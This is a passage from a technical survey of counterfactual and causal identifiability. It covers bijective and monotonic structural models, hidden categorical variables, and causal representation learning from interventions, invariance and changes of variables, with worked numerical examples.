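Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, study bijective mechanisms, in which the causes and the outcome together determine the noise exactly. Examples are Y = g(X) + U and Y = g(X) + s(X)U with s positive. They prove that two bijective mechanisms give the same counterfactuals if and only if a single invertible function, the same for all values of the causes, converts the noise of one into the noise of the other. Chen and Du extend this to whole models. Two bijective models with the same causal order and observed distribution are exogenously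 isomorphic if and only if such a function exists for each variable.

Bijectivity alone does not guarantee that these functions exist, since both coin models are bijective. The same problem arises with a continuous outcome. Suppose a trial finds that blood pressure is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 10 without treatment, and a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 20 with it. An untreated patient at 160 is one standard deviation above the mean, at the 84th percentile. With treatment, this patient's pressure would have been 150 if treatment preserves everyone's rank, or 110 if it reverses the ranks. Both mechanisms are bijective and fit the trial.

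Monotonicity rules out the second possibility. If the outcome always rises or always falls with the noise, and the noise is independent of the causes, then a patient's percentile is the same under every treatment. Their counterfactual outcome is therefore the value at that percentile in the other treatment group.

For outcomes with several components, Chen and Du use triangular monotonic models. These have the triangular form described earlier, except that a component may fall as its own noise component rises, provided that the direction does not vary with the causes. They prove that all models of this kind with the same observed distribution are exogenously isomorphic, provided that:

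- the analyst knows a causal order of the variables
- the noise terms of different variables are independent
- the observed distribution has a positive density everywhere

The proof uses the map from an outcome under one set of causes to the outcome the same case would have had under another set. This map carries the first conditional distribution to the second. It is triangular and increasing in each component, because any decreasing directions cancel. Exactly one increasing triangular map carries one positive density to another, as in the earlier uniqueness result, so all the models share this map. Chen and Du show that bijective models that share it are exogenously isomorphic.

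The conclusion covers every counterfactual, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. As with height and weight, someone has to choose the order of an outcome's components, and different orders can give different counterfactuals.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues also handle cases where the noise depends on the causes. In one test, they estimated the download speed a video viewer would have had if the player had chosen another picture quality. They used a simulator, so they knew the true answers, and compared their squared error with that of a standard method that assumes quality has no effect on speed. Their error was 4% of the standard method's when the player had sometimes chosen the quality at random. It was 10% when only the players' selection algorithms were assigned at random, and about the same when nothing was randomised but the data recorded the amount of video in the player's buffer,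 which determined the quality chosen.

### Using covariates to test the assumptions

An additional variable that carries information about the noise can partly replace the assumption of monotonicity. *On Pearl's Hierarchy* and the coin example show that counterfactuals cannot be learned from an ordinary trial alone, but many trials also record patients' characteristics beforehand. *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (Braun, Daoud and Peña, 2026) assumes that such a covariate affects the outcome only through the patient's hidden state, that treatment is independent of this state among patients with the same covariate value, and that the mechanisms are smooth and invertible.

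The true counterfactual map must then carry the untreated outcomes to the treated ones in every covariate group. Braun and colleagues prove that a map is consistent with the data exactly when it consists of a symmetry followed by the true map. A symmetry is a smooth invertible map that leaves the distribution of untreated outcomes unchanged in every group. As with additional environments, each new group can remove symmetries but cannot add any.

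In a two-dimensional simulation with a single group, any point in the plane could be the counterfactual outcome. Two groups narrowed this to two candidates, and four groups to one. For an outcome with d dimensions, d + 1 groups are enough if their noise distributions differ sufficiently, under a condition that Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues introduced. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that bijectivity is then sufficient even in several dimensions, with no need for a triangular form.

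Covariates also make an assumed mechanism testable. An analyst can use the mechanism to calculate each patient's noise value. If the mechanism is consistent with the data, the noise values have the same distribution in treated and untreated patients within each covariate group.

Braun and colleagues applied this test to an HIV trial with 532 patients on zidovudine and 522 on zidovudine plus didanosine. The outcome was two immune-cell counts, CD4 and CD8, after 20 weeks. They divided the patients into nine groups by their counts before treatment. They tested triangular mechanisms in both orders and a third type based on optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with the least total squared distance. All three passed, with p-values between 0.85 and 0.92. A deliberately reflected version failed, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

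Passing the test does not show that any of the three mechanisms is right. When the team rotated the noise in one treatment group, the test missed rotations of up to 10 degrees and reliably caught those of 30 degrees or more. The three mechanisms differed by a rotation of less than 7 degrees, so the test could not distinguish them. The choice mattered little for most patients, since the median distance between the triangular and optimal-transport predictions was 0.15 standard deviations. The test also assumes that the earlier cell counts have no direct effect on the later ones, and a violation could go unnoticed.

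### Responses that change direction

Monotonicity fails if the same disturbance can push an outcome in opposite directions under different circumstances, as can happen when a robot touches an object from different sides. *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) gives the example Y = sgn(X)U, where sgn(X) is 1 for positive X and −1 for negative X. If X and U are independent standard normal variables, this model has the same observed distribution as Y = U. But if we observe X = 1 and Y = 0.7, then had X been −1, Y would have been −0.7 under the first model and 0.7 under the second.

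Tan and colleagues replace monotonicity with a condition on how one model's noise converts to another's. Each mechanism must be invertible in its noise when its causes are fixed, and the conversion between its noise and that of any rival model with the same causal order and observed distribution must not depend on the causes. They prove that two such models are exogenously isomorphic if and only if the conversions between their noise do not depend on the causes.

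The equivalence makes clear exactly what monotonicity was needed for, but the condition is hard to satisfy. Any model with continuous noise independent of X has a rival that reverses the noise percentiles whenever X is negative, so that the 84th becomes the 16th. The rival's mechanism is invertible and its observed distribution is the same, but the conversion depends on X. Even ordinary monotonic models therefore fail the condition if every invertible rival counts, so something besides invertibility has to narrow the set of rivals. For instance, suppose the modeller allows only Y = U and Y = −U at each value of X, and U has a long right tail. Y then has a long left tail wherever the direction flips, so the flips are visible in the data.

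The experiments fit this reading. Tan and colleagues built a network with a switch for the direction of each response. On simulated mechanisms with sudden flips, its mean squared error on counterfactuals was 0.16, against 0.73 for a triangular monotonic model. In a simulated door-opening task, it correctly predicted whether another action would have succeeded in 96% of queries over three runs, while two alternatives reached 71% and 55%, though the first alternative predicted the door's angle more accurately. In a pushing task with fewer reversals, the new network scored 56% and a simple linear model 75%. The observed distribution and invertibility are not enough to locate the flips, so the gains presumably come from the restrictions built into the network and its training.

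### Hidden categories

Hidden variables are often categories, such as whether a student has mastered a skill. If a hidden variable has r categories, we can rename them in r! ways and adjust the rest of the model to match. Allman and colleagues show that this label swapping leaves causal effects among the observed variables unchanged. Suppose a hidden type H with two categories affects both a treatment X and an outcome Y. The result of setting the treatment to x is

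P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y | X = x, H = 1) P(H = 1) + P(Y | X = x, H = 2) P(H = 2)

Swapping the names of the types only changes the order of the two terms.

With several hidden variables, the causal graph that connects them can be ambiguous as well as their names. Lee and Gu study models with any number of yes-or-no latent variables, such as the skills that a test measures. For K skills, their main condition requires two separate sets of K questions. Each set must have an ordering in which the first question depends on one skill and each later question depends on one new skill and possibly some of the earlier ones. The skills are then identifiable up to their order, the meaning of "yes" and "no", and Markov equivalence of the graph that connects them. The first two ambiguities affect only naming, but the third can change causal answers, because teaching addition might improve multiplication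 in one graph and have no effect on it in an equivalent graph.

Even with a single hidden categorical variable, relabelling is sometimes not the only ambiguity. Allman and colleagues found a model with one hidden yes-or-no variable and four observed ones for which almost every observed distribution has four sets of parameters instead of the two expected from relabelling. We can read their numerical example as a study of a treatment, recovery and two other yes-or-no measurements. The hidden variable affects all four, and the treatment affects recovery and both measurements.

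| Group | Share of all patients | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated, group A | 16% | 60% |
| Untreated, group B | 56% | 20% |
| Treated, group C | 24% | 40% |
| Treated, group D | 4% | 10% |

Among the untreated patients, recovery and the two measurements are independent given the hidden type. The eight possible combinations of results have seven free probabilities, and there are also seven unknowns, namely the share of one type and three probabilities for each type. Except in special cases, the resulting equations have one solution, up to swapping the names of the types. The same holds among the treated patients. However, the data do not determine which treated group has the same hidden type as which untreated group.

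If A matches C and B matches D, the first type makes up 40% of patients, and treatment lowers its recovery rate from 60% to 40%. The second type makes up the other 60%, and treatment lowers its rate from 20% to 10%. Treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%, and treating no one would give 36%, so the treatment lowers recovery by 14 percentage points.

If A matches D and B matches C, the first type makes up 20% of patients. Treatment lowers its recovery rate from 60% to 10% and raises the rate for the other 80% of patients from 20% to 40%. Overall recovery is 34% if everyone is treated and 28% if no one is, so treatment raises recovery by 6 percentage points. Both matchings produce the same observed distribution.

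Counting parameters would not have revealed the problem, since the full model has 15 parameters and the observed distribution has 15 free probabilities. Directly comparing treated and untreated patients, whose recovery rates are about 36% and 29%, does not help either, because the hidden type influences who receives treatment.

A measurement that the treatment cannot affect would show which type among the treated corresponds to which type among the untreated. Suppose one of the two measurements were a genetic marker carried by 70% of one type and 20% of the other. Treatment would not change these percentages, so the treated group with 70% carriers would have to be the same type as the untreated group with 70% carriers. Allman and colleagues prove that, without an arrow from the treatment to one of the measurements, the parameters are identifiable up to label swapping for almost all parameter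 values, so only one causal effect fits the data.

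## What interventions reveal about latent causes

When the causes, effects and noise are all hidden, an experimenter has to find the right coordinates before asking which variable causes which. Interventions can help with both tasks, but some kinds don't help with either.

### Daylight and a lamp

Let Z₁ be the daylight outside a window, N the light from a lamp and Z₂ = Z₁ + N the total light in the room. We measure all three as deviations from their averages, and Z₁ and N are independent standard normal variables. A camera photographs the room and the view from the window, and each pair (Z₁, Z₂) produces a different photograph.

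In this model, daylight causes room light. A rival model has the latent variables Z₁ and N, with no arrow between them, and its generator adds the two before rendering the photograph. Both models produce the same photographs with the same frequencies. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) points out that every latent causal model has such a rival, because a modeller can move the structural equations into the generator and treat the noise terms as the latent variables.

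Intervening on daylight does not distinguish the two models. If average daylight rises by 3, average room light also rises by 3, through the arrow in the causal model and through the generator's addition in the lamp model. The intervention targets only Z₁ in both models.

Some soft interventions on the room light also fail to distinguish the two models. Suppose a faulty lamp flickers twice as much as before, so that Z₂ = Z₁ + 2N. This changes how room light is produced in the causal model and widens the distribution of N in the lamp model. Again, only one variable changes in each model, and the photographs still match.

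Suppose instead that an automatic system makes a hard intervention on Z₂, holding the room light at a level W drawn from a standard normal distribution independently of the daylight. (Hard interventions here include random settings like this one.) In the causal model, this cuts the arrow from Z₁ to Z₂. In the lamp model, the lamp has to make up the difference between W and the daylight, so N = W − Z₁, and the lamp dims when the daylight gets brighter. Its correlation with the daylight goes from 0 to about −0.71. The lamp model had no arrow between Z₁ and N, so describing this experiment requires adding one.

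Daylight and lamp, like any reparameterisation, are still valid coordinates for the new photographs. We can rule out the lamp model only because we assume that a hard intervention changes one variable and makes it independent of its causes.

Most of the results below also assume that the generator is smooth, invertible and the same in every dataset, and that there is no measurement noise. Many require the modeller to know the number of latent variables.

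### The same case before and after

The most informative data show the same case before and after an intervention. *Weakly Supervised Causal Representation Learning* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) studies such data in the form of image pairs. After the first image, a hard intervention gives one randomly chosen variable a new value, or no intervention occurs. All the other noise terms keep their old values, and the altered equations produce the second image. The data do not include which variable was the target.

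Brehmer and colleagues prove that two models give the same distribution of image pairs if and only if the models are isomorphic. Two models are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by reordering the variables and applying a separate invertible function to each causal variable and each noise term, so that the graphs, equations, generators and interventions all match. In their example of a row of dominoes, one model numbers the stones from the front and records whether each is standing, while the other numbers them from the back and records whether each has fallen. Because the mapping also covers the noise terms, it preserves counterfactuals, as exogenous isomorphism did for measured variables.

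The theorem requires real-valued variables and a positive chance of an intervention on each variable alone. Its proof uses the geometry of the image pairs. With two latent variables, each pair has four latent values, two from before the intervention and two from after. An intervention on one variable introduces only one new random number, so its pairs lie on a three-dimensional surface in this four-dimensional space, and each target has its own surface. Another model that fits the data must map these surfaces onto its own, so it must group the pairs by target in the same way. Since a hard intervention sets the new value independently of the old ones, the other model's version of that value cannot depend on the other variables either.

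Brehmer and colleagues tested their network on rendered scenes with three latent variables, using six causal graphs. It found the right graph in five cases and added one extra arrow in the sixth. It scored 0.98 out of 1 for disentanglement, compared with 0.57 for a similar network that assumed independent variables. The team let the untouched variables change slightly between the two images, which is more realistic but violates the theorem's assumptions.

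Such pairs are hard to obtain. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, consider them most plausible for systems recorded over time, where a random intervention may occur at any step. In fields such as biology, researchers more often have separate datasets from different experiments. They know which experiment each observation came from but cannot match individual cases across datasets.

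### Hard interventions in separate datasets

With separate datasets, element-wise recovery is the best possible result. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that if we reorder the latent variables and rescale each one, linearly or not, every intervention has a counterpart in the new coordinates that changes the same number of variables and gives the same observations. We therefore cannot learn the size of an effect in its original units. We can still learn the strength of each arrow as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution and the one we get by replacing the cause with an independent copy of itself, because this divergence is the same in all the equivalent models.

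The number of interventions needed depends on the generator. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), Squires and co-workers showed in 2023 that one hard intervention per latent variable is enough if the generator and the causal equations are both linear, and that fewer are not enough in the worst case. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) proves that one per variable is still enough when the generator is linear but the causal equations are not.

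Von Kügelgen and colleagues first treat two latent variables, with an arbitrary generator and arbitrary causal equations. They require one dataset without interventions and, for each variable, one with a hard intervention on it. The main difficulty is that nobody knows which dataset had which target, so a rival model might swap the targets and mix the variables to compensate. To exclude this, they assume that the mechanisms are not fine-tuned to each other. In the daylight example, this assumption concerns the probability density of a given level of room light under the automatic system, divided by its density under the ordinary mechanism. At least one continuous function of this ratio must have a different average when the daylight changes. They argue that this assumption would fail only by coincidence.

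With more than two variables, their theorem requires two different hard interventions on each. The modeller has to know which two datasets share a target, but not what the target is. The theorem also assumes faithfulness, meaning that influences along different paths never hide a dependence by cancelling out exactly. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) shows that neither the pairing nor faithfulness is needed if there is also a dataset without interventions.

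Removing the need to know which datasets share a target is a bigger improvement than it may appear. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for interventions on single variables, this information is equivalent to knowing all the targets, apart from the variables' names.

Recovering only the graph requires less. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) gives conditions under which the latent graph is identifiable from at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable, even when the number of hidden variables is unknown.

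### How scores reveal the target

The proofs by Varıcı and colleagues use the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of a probability density. It has one component per variable, which gives the rate at which the log density changes as that variable increases. For daylight and room light,

log p(z₁, z₂) = log p₁(z₁) + log p₂(z₂ | z₁)

An intervention on the room light replaces only the last term. That term contains z₁ and z₂, so the intervention changes the score components for the room light and its cause, the daylight. An intervention on the daylight replaces the first term, which contains only z₁, so only the daylight component changes. In general, an intervention changes only the score components for its target and the target's direct causes.

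If we compare the scores under two hard interventions on z₂, even the components for its causes cancel. Both interventions replace the last term with one that contains only z₂, so the scores differ only in the component for z₂.

The table below gives these differences for the daylight example in the true coordinates and in the lamp model's coordinates. Each entry is the score in the dataset named first minus the score in the other.

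| Datasets compared | Coordinates (Z₁, Z₂) | Coordinates (Z₁, N) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary; daylight with variance 4 | (−0.75z₁, 0) | (−0.75z₁, 0) |
| Ordinary; room light set at random with variance 1 | (z₂ − z₁, z₁) | (z₂, z₁) |
| Room light set at random with variance 1; the same with variance 4 | (0, −0.75z₂) | (−0.75z₂, −0.75z₂) |
| Ordinary; lamp flickers twice as much | (0.75n, −0.75n) | (0, −0.75n) |

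We cannot calculate these latent scores directly, but we can estimate the scores of the images. To get the difference in latent scores between two datasets, we multiply the difference in their image scores by the transpose of a proposed generator's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how each pixel responds to each latent coordinate. This works only for differences, because changing coordinates adds a term to each score for the change in volume. That term is the same in both datasets, so it cancels when we subtract.

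We can then search for the right coordinates by looking for the fewest changes. Suppose there are two hard interventions on each of the n latent variables. In the true coordinates, one component changes between the two datasets in each pair, so there are n changes in total. Varıcı and colleagues prove that no invertible encoder gives fewer than n, and that the encoders their method selects recover every variable separately. In the daylight example, the true coordinates give two changes. The lamp coordinates give three, because both components change in the third row of the table. To find the arrows, the method compares each intervention's dataset with the ordinary one. In this comparison, the components for the target's direct causes also change.

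If the pairing is unknown, the algorithm tries every possible pairing, and only the correct one satisfies all its constraints. Eight variables require up to 40,320 attempts.

The last row of the table shows why the type of intervention matters. When only the lamp's flicker changes, the lamp coordinates have fewer changes than the true coordinates, so choosing the model with fewer changes would favour the wrong one.

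*Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) had introduced this approach for linear generators. In later simulations with a nonlinear generator, Varıcı and colleagues gave their algorithm the pairing and the correct form of the encoder. With five latent variables, 25 observed variables and exact score differences, the error was 3% of the size of the true latent values, and the recovered graphs had almost no wrong arrows. When the scores were estimated from 100 samples, the error rose to 109%, which is worse than guessing zero for every value. The recovered graphs then had an average of 4.4 wrong arrows, compared with about five arrows in each true graph. The theorem holds for exact scores, and 100 samples were far too few to estimate them accurately.

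### When the arrow is never cut

Many real interventions weaken or alter a causal influence without removing it. Suppose a curtain halves the effect of daylight on the room, so that Z₂ = 0.5Z₁ + N. This rules out the lamp model, because Z₂ − Z₁ is now N − 0.5Z₁, which depends on the daylight. But it does not rule out a model that replaces the room light with Z₂′ = Z₂ + Z₁. This variable equals 2Z₁ + N without the curtain and 1.5Z₁ + N with it, so the curtain is a soft intervention on Z₂′ too. We learn that an arrow runs from the daylight to the other variable, but we cannot tell whether that variable is the room light or a mixture of room light and daylight.

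A thicker curtain that let through only a thousandth of the daylight would not rule out Z₂′, because the weight for Z₂′ would fall from 2 to 1.001, which is still an acceptable soft intervention. But if we know that the curtain blocks the daylight completely, we can reject Z₂′, because it would still depend on the daylight with a weight of 1. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) makes the general point that soft interventions can come as close to hard ones as we like and still not give the same guarantee.

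This ambiguity, in which a latent variable is mixed with one of its causes, provably affects only variables that are "surrounded". A cause surrounds a variable if it also directly causes everything that the variable directly causes. In the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, Z₁ does not surround Z₂, because it has no direct effect on Z₃. If we added some of Z₁ to Z₂, the equation for Z₃ would need a new term to subtract it again, and the weight of this term would be tied to that of Z₂ in every environment. Sufficiently varied environments would not produce such a coincidence. But Z₃ has no effects, so Z₂ surrounds it, and a modeller could add some of Z₂ to Z₃ without needing such a term.

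Jin and Syrgkanis show that, in linear models, having as many environments as latent variables is enough to recover the whole graph, and each variable up to a mixture with the causes that surround it. The noise terms must be independent, have different distributions and include at most one Gaussian. The weights on each variable's causes must also vary enough between environments, so environments that change only the noise do not count. The environments need not come from interventions on single variables. If each one changes just one variable, the number of environments needed can grow with the square of the number of variables.

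In simulations with five to ten latent variables, the algorithm recovered about 80% of the models. For one graph, the error between the learned and true variables was small for variables that were not surrounded and much larger for those that were, as the theory predicts.

The same ambiguity remains for arbitrary causal equations and generators, given several soft interventions on each variable and knowledge of which ones share a target. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that it is unavoidable in both settings. With a single soft intervention per variable and a linear generator, Varici and colleagues obtain a weaker result, in which each variable may stay mixed with any of its direct or indirect causes. If the causal equations are sufficiently nonlinear, they too recover the exact graph and limit the mixing to surrounding causes.

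Ng and colleagues allow a nonlinear generator and interventions that target several variables at once, and they don't need to know which environments share a target. They assume that each latent variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, or belongs to a related class in which the amount of noise can vary. They recover the full graph, and each variable up to mixing with its surrounding causes.

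One proof finds the causal order from third derivatives. A variable that causes no others enters the log density only through the squared distance between its value and the value predicted from its causes. Differentiating twice with respect to this variable leaves a constant, so a third derivative, with respect to any variable, is zero. The method uses this to find a variable at the end of the causal order, removes it and repeats the procedure. Earlier work used second derivatives, which are symmetric between two variables and so generally cannot give the direction of every arrow. However, even a chain of three variables requires more than ten environments that differ in sufficiently independent ways for the third-derivative method to work.

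Ni describes a 2026 result for nonlinear generators, where the latent variables follow a linear Gaussian model whose weights and noise change with an observed context. Each variable can be recovered up to order and scale, with no mixing, but this requires a reference context in which all the causal influences vanish, as the influence on the room light does when the curtain is completely opaque.

### Few experiments, several targets at once

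Intervening on latent variables one at a time takes hundreds of experiments if there are hundreds of variables. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) show in *Beyond identifiability* that the number of environments needed can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of latent variables if each experiment affects several variables at once. The experimenter does not need to know which variables each experiment affects.

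The model is linear, and an intervention removes both the influence of its targets' causes and the targets' own noise, so the targets no longer contribute to the variation in the data. The observations then vary only in directions determined by the columns of the mixing matrix that belong to the remaining variables. To isolate one variable's column, the method takes all the environments in which that variable is not intervened on and finds the direction of variation they share.

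For any two variables, the method must silence each at least once while the other is active. Six experiments are enough for 20 variables, because there are 20 ways to choose three experiments out of six, so each variable can be silenced in a different set of three. To recover the graph, the method also needs data without interventions at two noise levels, and the ratio between the levels must differ from variable to variable.

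This is consistent with the earlier result that linear models can require one intervention per variable, because that result concerns interventions on single variables. Lee and colleagues note that the logarithmic number is the best possible, even if the variables are measured and the intervention targets are known.

They also bound the error for finite samples, which most of the theorems above do not. With n samples, the error in the mixing matrix shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the bound takes about four times as much data. The only earlier bound they know of shrinks as n to the power −1/4, so halving it takes about 16 times as much. Recovering the graph requires its weakest arrow to be strong enough to stand out from the sampling error. They suggest applying the method to experiments that disrupt several genes at once, but a treatment that only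 reduces a gene's activity would not silence it as the model requires.

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proves that models with categorical latent variables can be identified without interventions, from a single observational distribution, if the links between latent and observed variables are sparse.

### Interventions that never separate two variables

The theorem of Brehmer and colleagues requires interventions on every variable individually, which Li and colleagues consider unrealistic for many systems. They keep the before-and-after pairs but allow interventions on arbitrary groups of variables. The data then generally identify only a causal abstraction, a coarser model that treats some groups of variables as single units. Li and colleagues give a criterion, based on the graph and the available intervention targets, for how coarse this model has to be.

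Suppose every intervention on a lamp changes both its colour and its brightness. A modeller could replace these variables with any invertible mixture of the two, and every intervention would still change both new variables. The modeller can therefore recover the lamp only block-wise, learning how the lamp as a whole affects the rest of the scene without being able to separate its colour from its brightness.

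The table summarises the main results, where d is the number of latent variables. "Each variable" means element-wise recovery.

| Data | Further assumptions | What is recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after pairs, hard interventions on each variable alone | Real-valued variables | Graph, equations and each variable | Brehmer and colleagues |
| One hard intervention per variable, plus ordinary data | Linear generator | Graph and each variable | Varici and colleagues |
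| One hard intervention per variable, plus ordinary data | Two latent variables, no fine-tuning | Graph and each variable | von Kügelgen and colleagues |
| Two hard interventions per variable | Known pairing, faithfulness | Graph and each variable | von Kügelgen and colleagues |
| Two hard interventions per variable, plus ordinary data | Pairing may be unknown | Graph and each variable | Varıcı and colleagues |
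| One soft intervention per variable, plus ordinary data | Linear generator | Which variables are direct or indirect causes of which; each variable mixed with such causes | Varici and colleagues |
| d varied environments | Linear model and generator, non-Gaussian noise | Graph; each variable mixed with surrounding causes | Jin and Syrgkanis |
| Many varied environments | Function of causes plus Gaussian noise, faithfulness | Graph; each variable mixed with surrounding causes | Ng and colleagues |
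| About log d environments, several variables silenced in each | Linear model and generator, two noise levels | Graph, targets and each variable | Lee and colleagues |
| Before-and-after pairs, hard interventions on groups | Depends on the available groups | A coarser causal model | Li and colleagues |

### Invariance without causality

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati et al., 2024) argues that causality plays a smaller part in these results than it seems to. On this view, we can identify latent variables because something about them stays the same across datasets. For example, an intervention on the room light leaves the distribution of the daylight unchanged. In before-and-after pairs, the variables that the intervention does not affect keep their exact values. In a time series, variables that are not intervened on keep following the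 same rule from one step to the next.

Time series fit poorly into the usual division between interventions and counterfactuals. Yao and colleagues note that an action partway through a recording differs from an ordinary intervention because it does not redraw the noise, and from a counterfactual because untouched variables still change in the meantime.

Their main theorem covers all these cases. Suppose we know which datasets share an invariant group of latent variables, and we train encoders whose output has the same invariance and keeps all the information about that group. The theorem guarantees block-wise recovery of the group, provided that the invariance would break if the output also depended on any other latent variable. If every variable forms an invariant group of its own, recovery is element-wise. Yao and colleagues derive 30 earlier identification results as special cases.

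The condition about leaks is hard to meet. When the automatic system sets the room light Z₂ at random with variance 1, the distribution of the daylight Z₁ stays the same, but so does that of Z₁ − 2Z₂, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 5 both before and after the intervention. An encoder that checks only for an unchanged distribution could therefore select this mixture instead of the daylight. A further intervention that sets the room light with variance 4 would reveal the mistake, because the variance of the mixture would rise to 17.

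Yao and colleagues also derive a new result showing that one soft intervention per variable identifies the latent variables, even with arbitrary equations and generators. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that surrounded variables stay mixed under soft interventions. The two results are compatible only if the condition about leaks excludes cases like the curtain, where Z₂ + Z₁ and Z₂ fit equally well.

To separate invariance from causality, Yao and colleagues invented an operation called a "nintervention". In a chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, they gave Z₂ a new distribution but let Z₃ respond to the old value of Z₂. No real intervention could change a cause without changing its effect in this way. The operation leaves the distributions of Z₁ and Z₃ unchanged, so by their theorem Z₁ and Z₃ should be recoverable as a block. They applied the training objective of existing methods for interventional data and concluded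 that these methods need only the invariance, not an intervention.

They also tested the idea on videos of ants, to estimate how exposure to a chemical affects grooming. The method penalised differences in prediction error between experiments. When the labelled videos came from only some of the experiments, a well-chosen penalty reduced the average bias in the estimated effect from 100% to 20% of the true effect. Too strong a penalty made the results worse.

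An invariance can show that two groups of variables are separate without showing which one causes the other. Yao and colleagues say that learning the graph often still requires interventions or assumptions about the graph itself. They also prove that variables with no invariance of their own are not identifiable in general. In the nintervention experiment, this applies to Z₂, the variable whose distribution they changed.

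## When a change of variables destroys causal meaning

Methods that learn from interventions leave different ambiguities. Some recover every variable, but in unknown units. Others recover a lamp's colour and brightness together without separating them, or leave a variable mixed with its causes. These are all invertible changes of coordinates, so none loses information. But setting one variable to a fixed value in the old coordinates may be a quite different intervention in the new ones.

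### An intervention that turns into copying

In the photographs of furniture, let x₁ be 0 for a desk and 1 for a bed, and let x₂ be 0 for an office and 1 for a bedroom. One of the earlier redescriptions kept the room but replaced the object with whether it was in its usual room. With 0 for "usual" and 1 for "unusual", that change of variables is

y₁ = x₁ xor x₂ and y₂ = x₂

The same formula turns y₁ and y₂ back into x₁ and x₂.

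*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses this map to show how a change of variables can alter an intervention. Suppose movers put a desk in every room, which sets x₁ to 0 and leaves x₂ alone. Mapping (y₁, y₂) back to the old coordinates gives (y₁ xor y₂, y₂). Setting the first entry to 0 gives (0, y₂), and mapping forward again gives (y₂, y₂), so in the new coordinates the movers have copied y₂ into y₁. A desk is in its usual room if the room is an office and out of place if it is a bedroom, so y₁ now depends entirely on the room. A hard intervention on y₁ would have made it independent of the room.

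The same construction works for any deterministic SCM. Let F be the function that applies all the model's equations at once, I an intervention and T an invertible map. The bijective translation of the model has equations T∘F∘T⁻¹, and the translated intervention is T∘I∘T⁻¹. A state solves the original model under I exactly when its image under T solves the translated model under the translated intervention. The translated model therefore never makes a wrong prediction, whatever T is. But the translation can turn an intervention that sets a variable to 0 into one that makes a variable depend on another.

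A semantically equivalent change of variables can still destroy causal meaning. Under the map (s, v) → (2s, v + s), the new shape coordinate does not depend on the background v, which is all a label rule requires. But the new background coordinate depends on the shape s, so an intervention on the old shape alone changes both new coordinates. For example, changing s from 1 to 2 while v stays at 2 moves the new coordinates from (2, 3) to (4, 4).

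### Concepts that stand for whole blocks

A learned representation often spreads one concept over several coordinates. Zaghw and colleagues use constructive abstraction, a strict form of causal abstraction developed by other researchers, to examine whether such a concept keeps its causal meaning.

Suppose two lamps have brightnesses a and b, and a photograph has brightness 2(a + b). A simpler model contains only the total light, a + b, and the photograph's brightness. Setting the lamps to either (1, 2) or (3, 0) sets the total to 3 and gives the photograph a brightness of 6, so the simpler model can predict the result whichever setting the experimenter chose. If the first lamp were closer and the photograph had brightness 2a + b, the two settings would give 4 and 6. No deterministic model that contained only the total could then predict the effect of setting it to 3.

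In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable depends on its own block of low-level variables, and no two blocks overlap. Setting a whole block counts as setting the corresponding high-level variable. The high-level and low-level models must agree on the result of every such intervention.

Zaghw and colleagues fix the blocks and ask which invertible maps T carry every constructive abstraction built on those blocks to another constructive abstraction. They prove that T may apply any invertible map within each block and then reorder the coordinates, but may do nothing else. The modeller must also track which coordinates belong to which concept after T is applied.

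If T has this form, setting a block to a fixed value becomes setting its new coordinates to another fixed value, and each concept still depends on a single block. For the converse, consider the abstraction whose high-level variables are the complete values of the blocks. If T preserves this abstraction, the complete value of each old block depends on only one new block. T⁻¹ therefore acts on each block separately, apart from the reordering, and so does T.

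The theorem is about preserving every abstraction, but a map that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular one. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with four binary variables in two blocks, where the first concept is x₁ xor x₂ and the second is x₃ xor x₄. Their map replaces x₁ with x₁ xor x₃, and x₂ with x₂ xor x₃. This mixes the blocks, but x₃ cancels out of the first concept, so each concept can still be calculated from one block by the same formula.

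Even in this example, the low-level intervention changes form. Setting (x₁, x₂) to (1, 0) becomes setting (y₁, y₂) to (1, 0) when y₃ is 0 and to (0, 1) when y₃ is 1. The concept equals 1 either way, but the experimenter no longer sets the block to a constant.

The theorem means that block-wise recovery is enough for interventions on whole blocks. Two laboratories whose models scramble the lamp's coordinates differently will still agree about what happens when they set the whole lamp to corresponding values, but they should not expect to agree about the effect of changing "coordinate 2 of the lamp". If a variable remains mixed with its causes, as often happens with soft interventions, agreement is not guaranteed in general even for interventions on the whole variable.

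The guarantee covers deterministic models and hard interventions, assumes that a correct abstraction is already known, and compares the models only by the results of interventions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter version in which each high-level mechanism must also correspond to a particular arrangement of low-level mechanisms. The paper works out which ways of dividing the variables into blocks allow this, but not how often typical examples meet the requirement.

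### Moving an intervention between models

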